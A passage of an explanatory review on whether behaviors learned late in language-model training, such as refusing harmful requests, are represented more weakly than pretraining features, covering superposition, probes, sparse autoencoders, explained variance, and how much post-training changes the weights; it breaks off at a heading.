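# Are behaviors instilled late in training represented more weakly than features learned in pretraining?

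## What does it mean for a behavior to be represented weakly?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the network learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and in doing so acquires grammar, facts and a wide range of writing styles. Shorter stages afterward train it to be an assistant that follows instructions, keeps to a character and declines harmful requests. Many researchers suspect that the network represents these later behaviors more weakly than what it learned in pretraining, and that this is why they are sometimes lost. This is hard to test as stated, because "weakly" can mean at least five things, and a behavior can be weak in one sense and robust in another.

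### The stages of training

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, a little at a time. Few developers publish how much data each stage uses, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data, settings and intermediate versions for a family of models. The table covers their Think model with 7 billion weights, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

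| Stage | Training material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic papers and other general text | About 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected data for math, code and question answering | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents | 50 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with answers to imitate | 45.4 billion tokens |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers, one better than the other | 150,000 pairs |
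| Reinforcement learning | The model's own answers, with scores | 1,400 steps |

The last three rows make up post-training. Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict text, but the text is now a good reply to a user. Preference training makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each step here used 64 prompts with eight answers each, so 1,400 steps produced about 717,000 answers.

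*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives a figure of 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens for the 7-billion-weight model, about 130 times as many as were used in supervised fine-tuning. Only a small share of the later data concerns safety. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of similar size on 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining, then fine-tuned them on 2.15 million conversations. About 150,000 of those conversations, or 7%, concerned safety, as did 26,000 of the 270,000 preference pairs. Behaviors instilled late are therefore usually trained on little data, and a fair comparison has to separate the effect of timing from the effect of the amount of data.

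The border between early and late training is also less sharp than it looks in the table. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for later training. A "late-instilled behavior" is one whose training signal comes mainly in post-training, even if earlier text contained examples of it. The usual example is refusing harmful requests.

### Activations, features and directions

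A language model consists of layers, and at every token each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, the list has 768 entries, and one can picture it as an arrow in 768-dimensional space. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the residual stream in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as a channel that the layers share, so what an early layer adds can stay available to later ones.

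A feature is a property of the input that the network computes and encodes in its activations, such as "this text is in French" or "this request is harmful." Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the picture that most later work assumes. Each feature has its own direction, a line through activation space, and the activation is approximately a sum:

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

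Here f₁ is the value of the first feature and w₁ is its direction. Some features need several independent directions, which together span a subspace. This picture is a working hypothesis, and some features may lie along curved surfaces instead.

A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but a network appears to encode far more than n features in it. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition and demonstrated it in small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Superposition works because rare features seldom occur together and because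 high-dimensional spaces contain enormous numbers of nearly perpendicular directions. It also causes interference, because reading one feature picks up a little of the others whose directions overlap with it. A feature in superposition has less than one dimension to itself, but the network may still use it well.

### Tools for reading and changing a network

The simplest tool is the linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of an activation's entries and compares it with a threshold. A researcher fits the probe to activations from inputs with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form. Probes can also find patterns of little interest, so careful studies fit a second probe to arbitrary labels as a control. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. *Language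 Models as Models of Language* (2024) reviews this measure and other safeguards.

A probe needs a label in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder does not. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. In the basic version that Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, sets out, an encoder computes c = ReLU(Mx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as Mᵀc. Training minimizes

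‖x − Mᵀc‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes using many dictionary entries at once. For a small Google model whose activations have 1,152 dimensions, Chopra used dictionaries of 16,384 to 262,144 entries.

Other tools intervene on the model. Ablation removes a direction, a neuron or a set of weights to see which behavior depends on it. Steering adds a vector to the activations to strengthen or weaken a feature. A low-rank update changes the weights along only a few independent directions. It is usually trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million parameters. A rank-8 update has 65,536, or 0.4% as many, and can change the matrix's output along at most eight directions.

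### Five measures of weakness

The measure closest to the everyday sense of "faint" is variance explained, the share of all variation in a layer's activations that one feature's value predicts. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, compute it by linear regression from the feature to the activation:

R² = 1 − E‖x − Wf‖² / E‖x‖²

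In this formula, x is the activation with its average subtracted, f is the feature's value, W gives the best linear prediction of x from f, and E is the average over inputs. R² is 1 if f predicts the activation completely and 0 if it does not help at all.

The result depends on the test inputs as well as the network. If a feature always shifts the activation by the same amount when present, the variance it produces is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of inputs that contain it. A feature present in 1% of inputs therefore produces about a twenty-fifth of the variance it would if it were present in half of them. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary conversations, and that alone would make "this request is harmful" look weakly represented in a test set drawn from such conversations.

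A second sense of weakness is that a behavior occupies few dimensions. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) counts dimensions using the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along a layer's principal directions (perpendicular directions in order of decreasing variance). The ratio equals 1 when a single direction carries all the variance, and the full number of dimensions when all directions carry it equally. To measure a particular behavior, the count should cover only the part of the activation that varies with that behavior. A yes-or-no feature needs just one direction, however far it shifts the activation, unless the network encodes it differently in different contexts.

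A behavior can also be weak in the sense that it acts on few tokens or in few layers. "Shallow alignment" refers to the finding that safety training changes output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a reply. Averaging over all tokens can hide such a pattern. If a feature explains 90% of the variance at five tokens in a hundred and none elsewhere, and all tokens vary equally, it explains only 4.5% on average.

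The fourth sense is poor decodability, meaning that a probe makes many errors when it predicts the feature from the activation. The R² above measures prediction in the opposite direction, and the two can give quite different results. The result also depends on the kind of probe, and a linear probe can score poorly even when the activation contains almost all the information about the feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two independent features, each 0 or 1, share one dimension, and the activation is the first minus the second. The best linear probe recovers half the variance of each feature, however rare they are. A probe with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it when the features are rare, because it fails only when both occur together.

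Finally, a behavior may be weak in the sense that it is easy to remove. Researchers can measure the effort required in several ways, including the size of the push needed to flip a feature, the number of directions they must ablate, and the number of further training examples needed to make the behavior disappear. These measures need not agree with one another, let alone with the other four measures of weakness.

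### Why the measures disagree

A layer with two features is enough to show the problem. Let its activation be

x = 3a·u + 1b·v

where a and b are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and u and v are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The average squared length of x is 9 + 1 = 10. Predicting x from a leaves an error of squared length 1, so a explains 1 − 1/10, or 90%, of the variance. Predicting it from b leaves an error of 9, so b explains 10%. The participation ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, as if the layer had little more than one dimension in use.

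Yet a and b are equal in probe accuracy, dimensionality and the effect of ablation. A probe recovers both features perfectly, because the sign of the reading along u (3 or −3) gives a and the sign of the reading along v (1 or −1) gives b. Each feature occupies one dimension, and ablating that dimension erases it completely.

Low variance makes b easier to disrupt than a, although it doesn't reduce the probe's accuracy when the layer is undisturbed. If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 along each direction, as interference from other features might, the probe misreads a about 0.1% of the time and b about 16% of the time. Even without noise, deliberately shifting the activation by just over 1 unit against b flips it, while flipping a takes just over 3.

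Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in a trained network. The network received 32 binary inputs and had to output an easy feature, the value of one input, and a harder one, whether the sum of four others was odd. It learned both almost perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last layer before the output. Smaller perturbations were enough to flip the harder feature. When they kept only the two principal directions with the most variance, the network still output the easy feature perfectly but performed at chance on the harder one, which needed at least four directions. Dropping the top directions instead had the opposite effect. The network was very small and the task artificial, and this result doesn't show how much of the gap came from difficulty and how much from learning order, which they tested separately.

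In language models, the gap between variance and function can be much wider. According to *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), 2 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance in the residual stream after an early layer. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, keeping only the 32 highest-variance directions of GPT-2's final layer raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 29.3 to 269, though those directions hold nearly all the variance. Pushing activations along high-variance directions barely changed the output. A small R² in such a layer may reflect a few very high-variance directions more than the feature. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the direction that a probe uses to tell true statements from false captured 0.49% to 29.3% of a layer's variance, depending on the task.

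Sparse autoencoders share part of this problem. In the two-feature layer, missing b adds 1 unit of squared error and missing a adds 9, so training favors a. Lampinen and colleagues warn that the method can overlook low-variance features for this reason. Dominant directions can also make its results unstable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found one direction with 93–94% of the variance at two layers of the model Pythia-1.4B. Handling that direction separately raised the agreement between autoencoders on their top 50 features from 14% to 68% at one layer and from 8% to 92% at the other.

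How easily a probe can read information from a model also need not match how much that information affects the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the parts of the activation belonging to the objects influenced the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count from the same parts, but changing them had no effect on the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related result for language models: many of the features that a probe relies on have little effect on behavior. A probe's accuracy is therefore good evidence that a monitor could detect something, but much weaker evidence that the model acts on it.

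Two measures of the same change can give different results. Chopra fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared its activations before and after. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the similarity of the raw activations stayed at 0.96 or above at every layer tested, while the similarity of a sparse autoencoder's descriptions of them fell as low as 0.557. For training on refusals, the two figures at a late layer were 0.980 and 0.707. This is likely because a few large components dominate the raw comparison and hide changes in small ones. But the autoencoder learned its dictionary from the model before fine-tuning, so part of the drop may come from a poor fit to the new activations. The result comes from one small model, so it is mainly a reason not to call a change small based on a single measure.

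### A small change can act on a strong feature

All five measures can describe what the network encodes, but much of the evidence about late training describes how much the network changed. A small change can produce a behavior that relies on a strongly encoded feature. Suppose a later layer in the two-feature network multiplies the activation along u by a number g and triggers a refusal if the result exceeds 1. While g is 0, the model never refuses. Training that raises g to 1 makes it refuse whenever a is +1, because the activation along u is then 3. The weight change has rank one, about as small as a change can be, yet the new behavior relies on a feature that explains 90% of the variance. Setting g back to 0 is an equally small change, and it removes the behavior while leaving the feature unchanged.

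In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the harder feature needed many more training updates than the easy one and ended up accounting for less of the variance in the model's representations.

A behavior such as refusal involves at least a feature that recognizes the request, a connection from that feature to the output, and the computation that produces the reply. Late training might build all of these or only the connection. If it builds only the connection, the behavior may be easy to remove even though the network recognizes harmful requests as firmly as it recognizes French. Intervening on a direction tests whether that direction affects the behavior, but a successful intervention does not show that the direction is the behavior's entire representation. Refusal is the leading test case, and Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that switches it on and off may be one of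 several structures that encode it across different layers and components.

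## Does learning something later make it weaker?

In small networks, features learned later tend to explain less of the variance in a layer's activations than features learned earlier. Timing is only part of the reason, because late features are often also harder to compute, rarer in the data or trained on fewer examples, and each of these can lower the variance they explain. When researchers vary these factors separately, a late feature is sometimes stronger than an early one.

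### Training the hard feature first

The best-controlled evidence comes from Lampinen and colleagues' task, in which a network reports an easy feature (the value of one input bit) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other bits is odd). The network had four hidden layers and learned from 4,096 examples. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard feature only about 5%. The network got both answers right on new examples, so this difference can't come from having learned one feature badly.

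Before any training, a linear probe could already recover the easy feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy, since random weights leave single input bits largely readable. The network then mastered the feature almost immediately in training. The easy feature's variance kept growing long afterward, especially while the network was improving fastest on the hard feature. Learning the hard feature therefore strengthened the encoding of the easy one. One clue to why is that the units that ended up with the most information about the hard feature had begun with the most about the easy one, and both signals grew together.

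To separate the effects of order and difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on both features at once, some on the easy feature first and some on the hard feature first. They added the second feature once the network had fully learned the first. Training the easy feature first made little difference, because networks learn it first anyway. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap in explained variance, but the easy feature overtook the hard one soon after it was added and still explained more variance at the end. In this task, order affected how much variance each feature explained, but difficulty had a larger effect.

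Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether these encodings affect the output. For each feature, they subtracted the activation pattern their regression predicts when the feature is absent from the one it predicts when the feature is present, then added multiples of the difference to the network's activations. A large enough shift flipped the network's answer about that feature on every test example. The answer about the other feature didn't change, except that extremely large shifts along the hard feature's direction also disturbed the answer about the easy one. As noted earlier, the hard feature flipped with smaller shifts than the easy one, but this network had learned both features together, so the result links fragility to low variance and doesn't show that late training alone makes a feature easier to flip.

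### A hard feature has several possible encodings

Some of the gap that remained after hard-first training comes from the way R² measures a feature. All the simple ways to encode a single input bit are linear transformations of one another. This isn't true of harder features. For example, exclusive or (XOR) is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. A network can compute it with one unit for "at least one bit is on" (OR) and one for "both bits are on" (AND), or with one unit for "only the first bit is on" and another for "only the second bit is on." These designs discard different information. The OR and AND units don't encode which bit was on when only one was, while the other pair doesn't distinguish both bits off from both bits on.

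A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a layer contains only the OR and AND units and the four possible inputs are equally likely. The activation is (0, 0) when both bits are off, (1, 0) when exactly one is on, and (1, 1) when both are on. Each unit has a variance of 3/16, so the total is 3/8. When XOR is 1, its value predicts the activation exactly. When XOR is 0, the best prediction is (½, ½), which misses by a squared distance of ½. The average error is therefore ¼, and

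R² = 1 − (1/4) / (3/8) = 1/3

XOR explains only a third of the variance in a layer whose only purpose is to compute XOR, even though subtracting AND from OR recovers XOR perfectly. The other design gives the same result.

Lampinen and colleagues allowed for this by predicting the activation from all 16 patterns of the four relevant bits. Each pattern gets its own predicted activation, so the regression captures any intermediate step that depends only on those bits. This correction left a large gap when the network learned both features together, but closed it when the network learned the hard feature first. In some of those cases, the hard feature came out slightly ahead.

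The correction overstates how much variance the hard feature explains, because it includes information about the four bits that is irrelevant to the answer. Even in an untrained network, the 16 patterns explain more variance than the easy feature. The experiment is good evidence that order and multiple encodings both contribute, but it doesn't show precisely how much each contributes.

Recognizing a harmful request depends on the combination of many words and their context, so a feature for harmfulness is more like the hard feature than the easy one. We should expect it to explain relatively little variance even if the model learned it early.

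### Frequency and usefulness

Features learned late are often also rare in the training data, and rarer features can be represented more weakly. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy features and two hard ones. One feature of each kind was present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The networks learned all four perfectly, but at each level of difficulty the rarer feature explained less variance. The researchers attribute this to common features receiving more training updates, so that the network learns them earlier. If so, frequency affects variance partly by changing the order in which features are learned.

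However, part of the result arises because rarity by itself lowers a feature's variance. At these frequencies, a rare feature would produce only 36% as much variance as a common one even if the network encoded both with shifts of the same size. The test examples had the same frequencies as the training examples, so the published comparison includes this effect.

In natural text, order, frequency and difficulty are hard to separate. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) tracked when language models learn grammatical distinctions during training. Within the first 100 steps, the models learned whether a verb takes an object. They learned finer classes of verbs after that, and relative clauses only after 1,000 steps. The order was the same in every run. The constructions seem to progress from simple to complex, but they also differ in frequency, and the paper warns that the order alone can't show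 whether complexity or frequency is responsible.

A feature's usefulness for the training task also affects how strongly it is encoded. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) studied small transformers that learn facts in more than one language and often fail to recall in one language what they learned in another. It proposes that a model encodes the language of a text strongly when the language is easy to recognize and helps predict the answer. A feature with both properties "will be learned early and dominate the representation." By this reasoning, a model might encode a request's harmfulness only weakly after pretraining, because harmfulness helps little in predicting ordinary text. Harmfulness becomes much more useful once training rewards refusals, so its encoding could strengthen late in training.

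### Exceptions to the pattern

Some combinations of network and training method weaken or reverse the advantage of easy, early features. For example, Lampinen and colleagues' simple networks ended up slightly favoring the hard feature when trained with Adam, a very common training algorithm, and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. This reversal didn't occur with plain gradient descent, and it appeared only at the very end of training. The easy feature still dominated when the network was already 90–95% accurate on the hard one. Small transformers trained on letter sequences kept the usual bias at every dropout rate tested.

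There is a clearer exception in image models. Lampinen and colleagues trained two kinds of network to report the color, texture and shape of an object. Both learned color first and shape last. In ordinary convolutional networks, color explained the most variance in the layer that pools information across the image. In ResNets, where shortcut connections carry each layer's input past it, color explained the most variance only briefly before shape overtook it. This reversal depended on the task, as ResNets favored color and texture too when the images contained two additional objects and the network had to give only yes-or-no answers.

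Lampinen and colleagues suggest that shortcut connections might favor features that depend on a large part of the input, such as shape. This could matter for language models, since transformers have similar connections and judging a request often requires reading all of it. But adding shortcut connections to their simple networks didn't change the bias, so the explanation is uncertain.

The experiment most like staged training used small transformers that learned the letter-sequence features one at a time. In the encoder, the part of the model that reads the input, the ranking of features by variance hardly changed after the model had learned the first few. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the existing encodings may have been good enough for the later features, which would leave the early ones with a lasting advantage.

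Order had a weaker effect in the decoder than in the simple networks. Each new feature disrupted the earlier ones, which then recovered, and the disruption grew with each addition. Because the decoder uses the same weights for every answer, the variance of some features rose before their own training started, so those introduced late did not start from zero.

### Language models encode how recently they learned something

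All these comparisons involve features that differ in difficulty or frequency. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) kept the material similar and varied only when the model saw it. They took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with an invented alias, so the model could not use what it had learned in pretraining. They split the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta language model with about 1 billion weights, on the facts about one group after another, with five passes through each.

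Afterward, they asked the model about each alias in a format that had not appeared in training, such as asking what the alias means. They averaged the activations for each group, which gave six points in activation space. The points lay close to a straight line, in the order of training, when projected onto a suitable plane. In four separate runs with different aliases, the lines were roughly parallel. Krasheninnikov and colleagues take this as a sign that the lines' shared direction may already have existed in the pretrained model.

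A linear probe could distinguish aliases in the first group from those in the last with about 90% accuracy, including aliases not used to fit the probe. Groups trained in neighboring stages were harder to tell apart. The researchers then trained the model for 30 more passes on all six groups mixed together, so nothing in this training rewarded keeping the groups distinct. Accuracy fell to about 63%, mostly in the first few passes, but stayed above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers suggest that training puts little pressure on a model to remove a distinction that does no harm.

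The probe's accuracy was 50% with groups mixed from the start, with a model that had not been fine-tuned, and with shuffled labels. Matching the groups on the size and distribution of their activations, or on measures of the model's confidence, removed little of the signal at most token positions. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5 models and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned with LoRA, where the probe reached about 85%.

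When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on an earlier group again, that group moved to the "most recent" end of the line, so the direction doesn't encode when the model first saw something. When they trained one group for 15 passes instead of five, it moved further toward the same end, so the amount of training matters too. The direction also doesn't track recency alone, because the groups kept their original order after mixed training, when the model had seen them all equally recently.

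Such a mark is itself a feature, and it doesn't measure the strength of the facts it accompanies, just as a feature for "this text is in French" doesn't measure how firmly the model encodes the text's content. A position on the recency line indicates roughly when the model last trained on an alias, but not how much variance the associated facts explain, how many directions they occupy or how easily further training would remove them. The plane that best fits the six averages contains only 1.13% of the variance in the activations, but this figure describes the mark, and the facts themselves could be strong or weak.

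If we treated the mark as a rough measure of strength, it would count against the idea that late learning is weak. Groups the model has never seen lie at one end of the line and the latest group lies at the other, and extra training moves a group toward the latest group's end. All six groups came after pretraining, though, so the experiment only compares late learning with slightly later learning. It shows that training order leaves a lasting trace even when the material is similar, but not that the trace makes anything weaker.

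### When fine-tuning reuses old features

The strength of a late behavior may depend less on when it was learned than on which features training builds it from. The behavior can be strong if it relies on a feature that pretraining already made strong, but if it needs a new feature, that feature has to start small.

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) works this out exactly for a very simple network. In essence, each input feature passes through two weights, w in the first layer and v in the second, and the feature's effect on the output is their product. After pretraining, the researchers keep the first-layer weights, reset the second-layer weights to a common value and train on a new task. If a feature has a large w, a small change in v changes the output substantially, so fine-tuning can quickly make use of that feature.

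When the new task has fewer examples than features, many solutions fit the data perfectly. Anguita and colleagues derive which of these solutions training reaches. In the table, a is a feature's effect after pretraining, b is its effect after fine-tuning, and Σ is the sum over all features.

| Outcome | What the solution minimizes | Which features it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | Σ b² / \|a\| | Those that pretraining made strong, with little further change |
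| New learning | Σ \|b\| | A small number, whether or not pretraining used them |
| No transfer | Σ b² | Many at once, regardless of pretraining |

Suppose two features always agree in the fine-tuning data, their strengths after pretraining are 1 and 0.1, and their new effects, b₁ and b₂, must add up to 1. In the reuse case, training minimizes b₁² + 10b₂², so the stronger feature contributes about 91% of the total effect and the weaker one 9%. With no transfer, each contributes half.

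In a fourth outcome, between reuse and new learning, fine-tuning refines a selection of the pretrained features. Anguita and colleagues prove a trade-off between taking advantage of pretraining and favoring few features. One number describes how fast the penalty for using a feature grows with b, from 1, which favors using few features, to 2, which favors using many. Another describes how much pretraining lowers the penalty, from 0 (not at all) to −1 (in full proportion to a). Their sum is always between 1 and 2, so training that takes full advantage of pretraining (−1) can't also have the strongest preference for few features (1).

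The outcome depends on the size of the weights before pretraining. Relatively large first-layer weights lead to reuse, and relatively small ones lead to new learning. There is no transfer if the weights are large overall or if the second layer is reset to a large value. Reuse works best when the new task needs the same features as the old one, new learning works best when it needs different features, and refinement works best when it needs only some of the old features.

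Anguita and colleagues also tested the theory on a ResNet. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes in a standard image dataset and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this with 50 random choices of classes. As predicted, the fine-tuned network did better on new images when the early layers started with smaller weights, and worse when all weights started larger. Fine-tuning also reduced the participation ratio in the last layer, and the remaining dimensions were largely ones the pretrained network already used. A drop in dimensionality after fine-tuning can therefore mean that fine-tuning has selected useful old features, and doesn't have to mean that the new behavior is weak.

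Lampinen and colleagues saw a similar preference for strong features. They trained a classifier to predict a new label from the activations of a network that had learned both the easy and the hard feature. The two features predicted the label equally well, but when both were highly predictive, the classifier relied mostly on the easy one. An early advantage in variance can thus carry over into later training, because new behaviors tend to rely on features that are already strong.

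The theory doesn't predict which outcome will occur when a language model goes through post-training. It assumes that training resets the output weights, whereas post-training normally starts from the existing ones. The ResNet also had nonlinear layers that the theory leaves out, and the researchers didn't control how many features the two tasks shared.

### From small networks to language models

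The networks in the easy-and-hard experiments differ from language models in more than size. Each feature was independent of the others and had its own output, while the features of a language model overlap and all contribute to predicting the next token. The networks also kept training on the old task while they learned the new one. In post-training, a language model no longer trains on most of the pretraining text, so it can lose old features as well as gain new ones. Lampinen and colleagues expect the bias toward easy features to persist in larger models, because these rarely train to convergence, where the Adam exception appeared. Deeper networks also showed somewhat larger gaps. But the researchers didn't test this on a large language model, and their percentages shouldn't be applied to one.

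Evidence from actual language models is mixed. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined relations such as a country and its capital. For each relation, it tested whether a single linear map could take the model's activation for the subject ("France") to its activation for the answer ("Paris"), and whether edits based on that map changed the model's answer as intended. The map worked almost perfectly once the subjects and answers had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B.

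In the OLMo models, this held at checkpoints from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens, so the number of repetitions mattered more than the stage of training. A low count didn't always mean poor performance. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although the pairs had appeared together only about 21 times and the edits worked just 44% of the time. As in the small networks, a model can perform well on something it encodes less cleanly. But the study compares frequent facts with rare ones across pretraining, and doesn't isolate facts that appear only at the end.

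Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, varied when they began mixing computer code into the training data and how much they used. Their models had 70 million and 160 million weights and were trained on 128 billion tokens, mostly web text. A mixture with 80% code gave the best results on code when introduced early, but when introduced at 105 billion tokens it did substantially worse than one with 10% code.

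Increasing the share of code did not make up for a late start. Results got steadily worse as the start moved from 42 billion tokens (with 10% code) to 63 billion (20%) to 84 billion (30%), even though the two later starts involved more code in total, roughly 13 billion tokens each compared with 8.6 billion. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model becomes less able to absorb large amounts of unfamiliar material as pretraining goes on.

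This is the most direct sign that lateness itself can matter in a language model, though it concerns performance and not the strength of any feature. The result may also have come from the size of each training update, which shrank over the run. It followed a standard schedule, under which updates are typically below a fifth of their peak size by 105 billion tokens. Code introduced late therefore had less effect per token, whatever the state of the network.

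Late material can also have an advantage, because no later training overwrites it. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) tests whether language models, like people, have more trouble with a second language the later they encounter it. The results fit two familiar tendencies of these models: they apply earlier learning well to new material, and they tend to forget old material when they train on something else, which in this setting puts the first language at risk.

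## How much of the network does post-training change?

By most measures, post-training changes a model's weights and activations only slightly. Reinforcement learning can work by adjusting a handful of parameters, and it often leaves most of the stored weights unchanged. Part of this is due to rounding in how computers store numbers, and activations change more than the usual before-and-after comparison suggests. The size of a change is also poor evidence of how strongly the network represents what it learned.

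### A few adjustable numbers can be enough

In 2020, Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer used the idea of intrinsic dimension to explain why fine-tuning works so well. Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the pretrained list θ₀. To measure intrinsic dimension, researchers adjust only a short list of numbers, z, and convert it into weight changes with a fixed random matrix P:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

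The intrinsic dimension is the shortest length of z at which training still reaches a chosen share of full performance, such as 90%. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, summarizes the 2020 result as showing that fine-tuning operates in a low-dimensional subspace. This subspace consists of possible weight changes, so its dimension doesn't measure how many dimensions a feature occupies in activation space. It also doesn't measure how many weights change, because a random P can spread each adjustment over all of them.

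In 2021, Hu and colleagues introduced LoRA, which trains only low-rank updates to weight matrices. At rank 16, the update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 parameters, or 0.78% of the number in the matrix. But the developer chooses this rank in advance. As Billa notes, Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that unrestricted fine-tuning produces changes with an effective rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA ranks. A low-rank update may be enough for a task even if unrestricted fine-tuning wouldn't produce one.

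Reinforcement learning can succeed while training far fewer parameters than LoRA normally does. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) kept the strongest directions of each weight matrix fixed and trained a few parameters, shared across many matrices, that control how each matrix combines those directions. Training 13 parameters (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, to 91% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Supervised fine-tuning of 13 parameters reached only 83%.

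It is unclear how much of the 91% was improvement, because Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. Their average over GSM8K and five other math tests is more informative. The model averaged 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, 53.2% with 196, and 55.2% when training could adjust all 7.6 billion weights. Training 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the gain from training all the weights, although the scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from an earlier study.

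Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs so few trainable parameters because it supplies so little information. With four attempts per problem and a right-or-wrong score, each problem provides at most four bits per pass. A written solution contains much more, including wording that has no bearing on the answer, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce all of it. They also suggest that the model may already have had the necessary knowledge, so that training mainly changed its style, for example by making its solutions longer.

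Two other results fit this explanation. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best performance, and Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Meta's Llama models, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining included problems similar to those in the tests. All the tests were in math, so they don't show that training a few parameters could teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

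### Sparse changes of nearly full rank

Reinforcement learning seems to leave most weights unchanged even when it can update all of them. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, which the paper defines to include preference training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights kept their values, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning.

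In the two models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined layer by layer, a similar proportion of entries changed in nearly every weight matrix, except in the normalization layers, which hardly changed. In four models, the updates were also nearly full-rank, with an average rank over 99% of the maximum.

An update can be sparse and still have full rank. Changing only the diagonal entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix leaves 99.98% of the weights unchanged, but the update has full rank because each changed weight is in a different row and column. Adding the same nonzero number to every entry changes all the weights, but that update has a rank of one.

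Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs, freezing the weights that had not changed the first time, to test whether those weights mattered. The resulting models matched or beat the originals on every test, and no weight differed from its counterpart by more than 0.0001. Which weights changed was also partly repeatable, as two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

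How many weights change seems to depend more on the training data than on the type of training. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, 91% of the weights stayed the same, even though this was supervised fine-tuning. Preference training on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. The researchers suggest that a model needs little adjustment to learn from text to which it already assigns high probability.

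The high rank of these updates is also less informative than it seems, because rank counts every direction, however small the change along it. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter test, which splits an update into rank-one parts, keeps only the largest and scales it up to the size of the whole update. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), a model with such a rank-one update reasons almost as well as the fully trained model, and restoring more parts makes very little difference.

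If the largest part had 4% of the update's squared size, the scaling in this test would make it five times as large as it was in the trained model. The result shows that one direction can be enough for the improvement, but the trained model may still have relied on many.

### Rounding hides small changes

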